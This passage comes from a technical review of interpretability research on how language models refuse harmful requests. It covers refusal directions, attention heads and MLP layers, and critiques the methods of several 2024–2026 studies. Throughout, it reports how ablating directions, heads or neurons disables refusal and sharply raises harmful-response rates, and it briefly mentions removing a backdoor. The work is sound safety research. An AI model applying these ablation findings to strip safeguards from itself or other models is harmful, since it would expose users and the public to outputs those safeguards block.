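A single threshold also predicts the growing effect that Wollschläger and colleagues take as evidence of separate mechanisms. In the example above, removing either channel leaves the other at 3, so the two are independent in the relevant sense. A more blatant request might put (5, 5) into the stream. Removing one channel then leaves a total of 5 and the model still refuses, while removing both leaves 0 and it doesn't. Removing both directions therefore stops refusal on more prompts than removing either one alone, even with one mechanism.

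The researchers acknowledge a further limitation of the search. It used the same target responses for every direction, and they had generated those responses by adding or removing the difference in means. The search could easily have missed directions that produce some other style of refusal.

### Chains, thresholds and backups

The ablation results suggest that the refusal directions do not act as backups for one another, unlike the backup heads in the names task. If either of two directions could produce refusal without the other, the model would still refuse without one of them. When removing either one stops refusal on the same prompt, both are necessary for that prompt.

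| How directions A and B produce refusal | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A produces B, and B produces refusal | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Joint threshold: neither is enough without the other | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Redundancy: either is enough | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Separate routes: some prompts use A, others use B | Stops for A's prompts | Stops for B's prompts | Stops |

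Measuring one direction while removing the other helps distinguish a chain from a joint threshold. In a simple chain, removing A weakens B but removing B doesn't weaken A. With a joint threshold, removing either one doesn't affect the other. In the orthogonal pair that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, removing either direction weakened the other, which could happen if each affects the other at different layers. Their representationally independent directions can't form a chain, at least at the token they measured, so a joint threshold or separate routes would fit better. Harmfulness and refusal, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, look more like a chain in which the model assesses harm first.

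Researchers often can't distinguish a joint threshold from separate routes using only an average over prompts. If removing A stops refusal on 60 of 100 prompts and removing B also stops it on 60, refusal must depend on both for at least 20 prompts. If each removal stops refusal on only 36, the two sets of prompts may not overlap. Removing the first representationally independent direction stopped refusal on roughly 36% of prompts. Researchers would have to report which prompts changed, not just how many, to distinguish the two explanations.

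A search that removes directions one at a time and keeps only those with a large effect will miss a backup direction. To find one, a researcher would have to remove the main direction first and then look for whatever still produces refusal, as with the backup heads.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others involve requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. They estimated a direction for each kind in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones.

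In Gemma, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and a set of prompts designed to test for excessive refusal. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because repeated estimates for the same kind had average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99.

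A similarity of 0.5 is also weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Ten of the 11 directions were calculated by subtracting the same average, taken over benign prompts from one pool. Let a and b be the averages for two kinds of refused request and c the benign average, and suppose all three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Then (a − c)·(b − c) = 1, and each difference has length √2, so the cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Two unrelated kinds of refusal could therefore have a similarity of 0.5, which is a typical value.

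Adding the directions gave more uniform results. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, chosen so that the intact model refused half of each set. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each set. Most directions had a similar effect on the other two models, but the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen.

Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. Part of the similarity between their effects is a ceiling effect. At a lower strength in Gemma, the share of benign requests refused ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the direction. The stated reasons also differed. With the direction for requests that exceed the model's abilities, all 25 of Gemma's responses to harmful requests cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. This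 pattern was weaker in the other two models.

Removing a direction estimated from safety refusals was more selective. The table gives the share of 47 requests of each kind that the model still refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
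| Safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

Gemma had refused all of these requests before the ablation, so the ablation also removed more than half of its refusals of impossible or unclear requests. This suggests that those refusals depend partly on the safety direction. The other columns are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose the requests by Gemma's behaviour. A low figure for Llama or Qwen could mean that the model rarely refused those requests even before the ablation. Llama also still refused 43% of the requests that raised general safety concerns, so some of the refusals that remained were about safety.

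### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals that the prompt demands. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control safety refusals, and extra dimensions added little. Three ways of estimating directions could give comparable control. But when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even a harmless one about nuclear physics, removing five dimensions didn't reliably stop the refusals. The researchers counted a response as a success only if it was also coherent, so broken text couldn't improve the score.

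This resembles what happened to Llama-2 with its system prompt. A model instructed to refuse may do so through its general ability to follow instructions, which we wouldn't expect to find in a few directions. The test may also exaggerate the difference, because it removed the directions only in the middle third of the layers. Later layers could have drawn on the instruction again and restored what was removed.

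### How much depends on the estimate

A direction may fail to stop refusal because the model does not rely on a single direction for refusal or because the estimate was poor. Joad and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell which. They tested directions on requests of all 11 kinds that each model normally refused. In Gemma, the direction from one large safety dataset stopped only 1.8% of the refusals. Another direction, estimated from the same number of prompts in the same dataset, stopped 75.8%. Its examples had been selected by whether the recorded response was a refusal. The safety direction in the table above evidently came from one of the more effective samples.

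This gap is larger than most of the differences between kinds of refusal, so if one kind's direction fails to affect another kind, that is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. The more effective direction, which allows a better comparison, stopped 96% of Gemma's refusals based on content policy but only 25% of its refusals of unclear or impossible requests. In Qwen-7B the figures were 92% and 76%. The two groups of refusals therefore seem to depend on rather different directions in Gemma and on much the same direction in Qwen.

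Refusal may well have a shared core, as Joad and colleagues also argue, but a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds is an unreliable way of finding it. Directions from the plain mixture stopped 35–46% of refusals on average, and in Qwen the result ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts they happened to draw. Joad and colleagues base their argument on the mixture stopping 70–87% of refusals across the three models, but in their detailed results those figures are for other sets of prompts, including the selected safety examples for Qwen.

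The choice of harmless prompts used to estimate the direction also matters. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a direction at one layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, lowered a score for the model's preference for refusing by 7.10. When the direction was estimated from a different set of harmless prompts, the score fell by 1.79, about a quarter as much.

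The clearest counterexample so far is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it replies. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction estimated at the end of the prompt stopped 4% of refusals and left the text coherent, while removing one estimated at the end of the reasoning stopped none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The paper concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model. Its results show only that these three estimates failed, and a search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might find a direction that works. Still, a model that reasons about a request over hundreds of tokens has more opportunities to reach a refusal without the removed direction.

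### Which claim survives

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean that at least one such direction exists or that only one does. The first claim has held up well for the behaviour that Arditi and colleagues tested. In many chat models, removing a single direction stops most refusals of plainly harmful requests with little damage to other abilities, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues called their result an "existence proof".

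The representationally independent directions show that there is more than one such direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of them, the activations lined up with the difference in means almost as closely as before, yet the model answered some requests that it would normally refuse. The usual amount of the difference-in-means direction was therefore not enough to make the model refuse those requests. Adding a large amount of it to a harmless prompt can still cause refusal, just as 5 units in one channel can exceed a threshold that is normally exceeded by 3 units in each.

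All these directions may still feed a single later decision, as in the joint-threshold example, and none of the experiments rules this out. The claim also can't extend to every refusal, because a safety direction only partly controls the refusals produced by instructions to refuse, questions without answers and requests beyond a model's abilities.

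## Finding the heads and layers that produce refusal

Projecting a direction out of the residual stream can stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't show which heads and layers wrote that direction. To find them, researchers measure how much each component writes along the direction, then ablate the largest contributors and check whether the model still refuses. Ablating even the largest contributor can make no difference, which is one reason published lists of "safety heads" disagree.

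### Ranking components by what they write

Because the stream is a sum, its projection onto the refusal direction r is also a sum:

r·x = r·embedding + r·a₁ + r·m₁ + r·a₂ + r·m₂ + …

A researcher can compute every term, including one for each head, from a single run per prompt, without ablating anything. But a large term shows only that the component writes a lot along r.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the total projection onto r is above 5. Component A adds 4 to the total on every prompt. B and C each add 3 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. D adds nothing, but it detects harm and writes the result in another direction, which B and C read. The total is 10 on harmful prompts, so the model refuses, and 4 on harmless ones, so it answers.

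| Component | Writes on harmful prompts | Writes on harmless prompts | Total on harmful prompts without it | Still refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |

The model still refuses when component A, which ranks first, is removed. D is the only component whose removal stops refusal by itself, even though it ranks last. Ranking components by the difference in how much they write on harmful and harmless prompts would put B and C above A, which writes the same amount on both, but would still fail to identify D.

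Removing any two of A, B and C also stops refusal, because the total falls to 3 or 4. Testing components one at a time would miss this, even in a model with no self-repair.

### Component sets in four models

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of layers that together account for the effect of projecting out r. They removed r from the output of individual attention and MLP layers just before each output joined the residual stream. This leaves the layer's output in other directions unchanged, so the test is much narrower than ablating the whole layer.

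They tested Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. For each model, they estimated r as a difference in means and chose the layer where projecting r out of the residual stream had the largest effect. Only components before that layer could have contributed to r there, which left 27 to 39 candidates, including the embedding. They measured the share of 512 held-out harmful requests that received a response that a version of Llama Guard classified as harmful.

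The 39 candidates can form about 550 billion possible sets, far too many to try. Siu and colleagues therefore began by projecting r out of every candidate's output, then dropped candidates from the set one at a time, leaving the outputs of dropped candidates unchanged.

In the first stage, which used only projections, the researchers repeatedly dropped the component that contributed least to lowering the stream's average projection on harmful prompts. They stopped before losing more than 5% of the reduction. In the second stage, the model answered 463 validation requests, and they repeatedly dropped the component they could remove with the smallest fall in the rate of harmful responses. They stopped when dropping any other component would have lowered that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

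| Model | Attention layers in the set | MLP layers in the set | Share of upstream components | Effect, relative to projecting at one layer | Harmful responses when only the excluded components are treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

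The figure above 100% depends on the baseline. Mistral gave harmful responses to about 85% of requests when r was projected out of the stream at one layer, and to 93.6% when r was projected out of every upstream component, which also changes the input to earlier layers. In all four models, the sets reproduced between 90% and 96% of the effect of projecting r out of every upstream component.

The last column tests whether the chosen components can produce refusal without help from the others. Gemma and Phi still refused nearly every request when the excluded components wrote nothing along r. In Qwen, the same ablation of the 28 excluded components led to harmful responses to about a third of the requests.

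Siu and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly. But a model with redundant sources of refusal would keep refusing when it loses one of them. In Qwen, treating the chosen set produced harmful responses on about 85% of requests, and treating the rest produced them on about 35%. These rates add up to about 120%, so if the intact model refuses nearly everything, either treatment alone stops refusal on at least about a fifth of the requests. On those requests refusal depends on both groups, as it would if their combined contribution had to reach a threshold.

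Removing r from fewer components also did less damage in one model, Phi-4-mini. Removing r from every upstream layer lowered its score by 22.4 points on a general-knowledge test and 28.1 on school mathematics. With the smaller set of components and the projection restricted to about half of the stream's channels, the drops were 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of Phi-4-mini's layers evidently write along r for purposes unrelated to refusal. The other three models lost at most 3 points either way.

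### Attention layers discriminate and MLP layers add a constant

To measure how the sets contribute to r, Siu and colleagues subtracted each component's average output on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, then projected the difference onto r. Attention layers made the largest contributions, and MLP contributions were smaller and more evenly spread. Together, the components in each set accounted for 50–63% of r.

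The MLP layers generally wrote towards r on both harmful and harmless prompts, as A does in the example. Several attention layers behaved more like B and C. They wrote towards r on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones they wrote almost nothing along r or wrote against it.

Yet MLP layers outnumber attention layers in the four sets by 32 to 13, probably because setting a layer's projection to zero also removes its constant part, which can matter a lot if the model refuses above a threshold. Setting each layer's projection to its average on harmless prompts instead would show how many of the 32 MLP layers carry information about the request.

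The same distinction explains an odd result in Qwen. Two MLP layers contributed negatively to r, but leaving either one out of the set lowered the rate of harmful responses by about 10 points. For example, a layer that writes 3 on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones contributes −1 to the difference in means. It still adds 3 to the total on a harmful prompt, so projecting it out makes refusal less likely.

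### Sufficient sets that are neither smallest nor unique

In the example, projecting r out of any two of A, B and C stops refusal. A search that starts with all three can drop any one of them and still stop refusal, so the pair it ends with depends on which it drops first. Siu and colleagues similarly found that leaving out any single component made almost no difference at the start of their second stage.

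Ties like this were common. On 55–73% of the steps, at least two components were within half a percentage point of each other, and the program chose between them by name. Siu and colleagues also tried breaking the ties at random, in four runs per model. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in every run, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. The recurring components are better candidates for follow-up work than the full published lists.

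The sets aren't the smallest possible either. Allowing a loss of 10 points at the second stage removed one or two more components from each set, and the result on held-out requests fell by less than 5 points. The search is more sensitive to the first-stage threshold. In Siu and colleagues' own figures, keeping 90% of the projection effect instead of 95% lowered the rate of harmful responses from 89% to 69% in Qwen and from 92% to 74% in Phi. These drops contradict their statement that results stay within about five points of the main setting for every threshold they tried.

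They also claim that refusal is concentrated in particular channels of the residual stream, because 51–54% of the channels hold 95% of r's squared length. A vector with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution is about as concentrated, since the largest 55% of its entries hold 95% of its squared length. As a control, they rotated r at random, kept its largest entries and projected out the result, which had little effect on refusal. But a randomly rotated direction is just a random direction, so we would expect removing it to have little effect whether or not refusal favours particular channels.

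### Safety heads

Ablating a whole attention head removes everything it writes, including signals like D's that never point along r. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked heads by what happens after such an ablation. Their score for head h on a harmful query q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

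score(q, h) = sum over tokens t of p(t) × ln[p(t) / pₕ(t)]

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and pₕ(t) is the probability with the head ablated. Zhou and colleagues reason that an aligned model's refusals are very uniform, so any large departure from them probably means the model is moving towards answering.

The score doesn't show whether an ablation moved the model towards answering or only changed the wording of its refusal. Suppose a model opens with one refusal phrase 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. An ablation that swaps the two percentages scores 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, though the model refuses as often as before. An ablation that cuts the chance of refusing from 90% to 50% scores only 0.37 if there is only one alternative to refusing. A high score therefore has to be checked against the responses, and Zhou and colleagues provided that check.

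They used a different score for a whole dataset. They collected the final layer's activations on all the harmful queries, extracted the main patterns of variation across the queries, and did the same after ablating a head. The score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of patterns. They then used a greedy search to build groups of up to about five heads, at each step adding the head that raised the score most.

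Ablating the highest-scoring head for each query raised the rate of harmful responses from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B, which is built on the same base model. Most of Llama-2's 1,024 heads had a negligible effect when ablated alone.

Zhou and colleagues got these results with an unusual ablation that left the head running but made it attend equally to every token so far. They also tried the more familiar method, scaling the head's output to almost zero. The table gives the rise in Llama-2's rate of harmful responses on two sets of requests, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

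| How the heads were chosen | Attention made uniform | Output scaled to almost zero |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole dataset | 63 and 68 points | 0 and 2 points |
| Separately for each query | 50 and 46 points | 30 and 22 points |

The two methods' top-ten lists of heads hardly overlapped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract crucial information from the prompt. If so, losing a safety head should do harm under both methods, because a head with almost no output can't pass on that information either. A head with uniform attention still outputs a blend of every token in the prompt, and this blend may cause later layers to represent the request as harmless. The damage would then come from misleading information rather than missing information. Zeroing the heads that the uniform-attention method selected would help to settle the question.

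In another test, they replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, and the chat model remained almost as safe as before. The heads therefore seem to have learned most of what they contribute to refusal before safety training. This fits the evidence that the refusal direction also exists in base models.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by projection. For each harmful prompt, they projected every head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction and took the absolute value. They then masked the heads with the largest values and let the model respond. With this ranking, a head that writes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that writes equally strongly towards it.

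In four models with 7–8 billion parameters, masking a moderate number of heads sharply increased the share of harmful responses to 50 test prompts. Many of the same heads ranked near the top on every prompt. These heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas the heads Zhou and colleagues had found were mainly in early layers.

Both groups tested Llama-2 7B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Both lists could be correct, because the two rankings measure different things. Projection finds heads that write the direction themselves, like B and C, and these must come late enough for the model to have processed the request. Scoring heads by the effect of ablating them can also find heads like D, which act early and influence refusal through other components.

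Huang and colleagues then tried to make refusal depend on more heads. They trained the models further on the models' own responses to 256 harmful instructions, using dropout to switch off each whole head with a probability of one half at every step. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve other abilities, and kept all the heads on for those.

After training, harmful responses rose much more slowly as the researchers masked more heads. The models also resisted adversarial prompts far better, although one still gave harmful responses to 21% of these prompts under one method. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

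This only weakly supports the suggestion that dropout can create backup heads. The original models used for comparison had no extra training on refusals, so some of the improvement may come from the refusal examples rather than from switching heads off. Repeating the training with every head left on would separate the two effects.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads reduce refusal, so ablating them should make a model safer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations and applied it at each token. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning on a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

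Those closing tokens are nearly the same on every request, so the drop must depend on information from earlier in the text, which attention heads carry forward. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output at that point through the probe by itself:

head score = w·(the head's output) + b

where w and b are the probe's weights and constant. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Zeroing the top 3% in this ranking brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. Without any intervention, two of the models they studied gave harmful responses to 31–32% of requests on one benchmark and 19–38% on another.

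The ranking is based only on each head's direct contribution to the probe's score, so it would miss a head that suppresses refusal by changing what a later layer does. Yin and colleagues warn that self-repair can limit the effect of ablation and that the same heads may serve other tasks. They also rescaled the layers' outputs after each ablation to keep the text from collapsing, and they didn't generate text with more than 3% of the heads removed.

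### Why the findings conflict

Two further studies add to the disagreement. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, examined Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. When the reasoning is switched off, an empty space remains where it would have been. They selected heads that attended strongly to this space on harmful requests and found that the most influential ones were in the lower layers. Ablating these heads reduced a probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did. The probe measures the model's internal state, so its score is less direct evidence than a change in the model's responses.

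*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to learn which heads and MLP neurons to switch off. In Llama-3.1 8B, switching off 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.8% to 96.9%. A search restricted to heads selected 8.89% of them and raised the rate to only 60.2%, while a search restricted to neurons selected 0.32% of them and raised it to 96.1%. A search restricted to heads will therefore find "safety heads" even in a model where switching off a smaller share of the neurons has a larger effect on the same behaviour.

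| Study | How it ranks or selects parts | What it removes | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in the output or final activations after ablation | The head's selective attention, or its output | A few heads, mainly early |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of the projection onto the refusal direction | The head's output | Heads in middle and upper layers |
| Yan and colleagues | Attention to the empty reasoning space | The selected heads | Heads in lower layers |
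| Yin and colleagues | A probe applied to the head's output | The head's output | Deep heads that oppose refusal |
| Siu and colleagues | Projection, then behaviour | Only the part along the refusal direction | A few attention layers and more MLP layers |
| Yu and colleagues | A mask learned by gradient descent | The outputs of heads and neurons | Neurons that need little help from heads |

Some of these researchers asked different questions. Siu and colleagues, for instance, considered only layers before the one where they measured r, so they couldn't have found the deep heads that Yin and colleagues found. Yin and colleagues also studied models that often comply with harmful requests, and heads that oppose refusal should be easier to find in such models.

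Redundancy also makes the results harder to interpret, because tests of single heads can miss parts that matter together, and searches over groups can return different sets. A mask trained for its effect on the responses is even less constrained, so it may select parts whose removal happens to disrupt refusal, even if the intact model doesn't use them to detect harm.

### Broken text

Incoherent text can distort these results in either direction, because a search for refusal phrases counts it as a loss of refusal and a harm classifier usually rates it as safe. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time left refusal unchanged, and that when heavier ablation appeared to remove refusal, the model was producing gibberish.

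In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the rate of harmful responses peaked when they ablated about three heads. It then fell because the model began to produce nonsense, which they scored as a failure to elicit harm, and not because the model had become safer. The same scoring would make Yin and colleagues' result look better than it was, since they hoped to see harmful responses fall. Their limit of 3% reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

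Yu and colleagues used ablation to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when a trigger phrase appears. When they left out one technical step of their method, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell from about 72% to 0.0%, so the model could no longer do much of anything.

Fluent text can also be misleading. When Huang and colleagues masked many heads in Qwen 7B, the model often apologised and replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. Such replies made up 0% of the total with 50 heads masked, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A search for stock phrases would count the apology as a refusal, and a harm classifier would rate the reply as safe. Both results would suggest that the model could refuse again, though it had probably stopped understanding the request.
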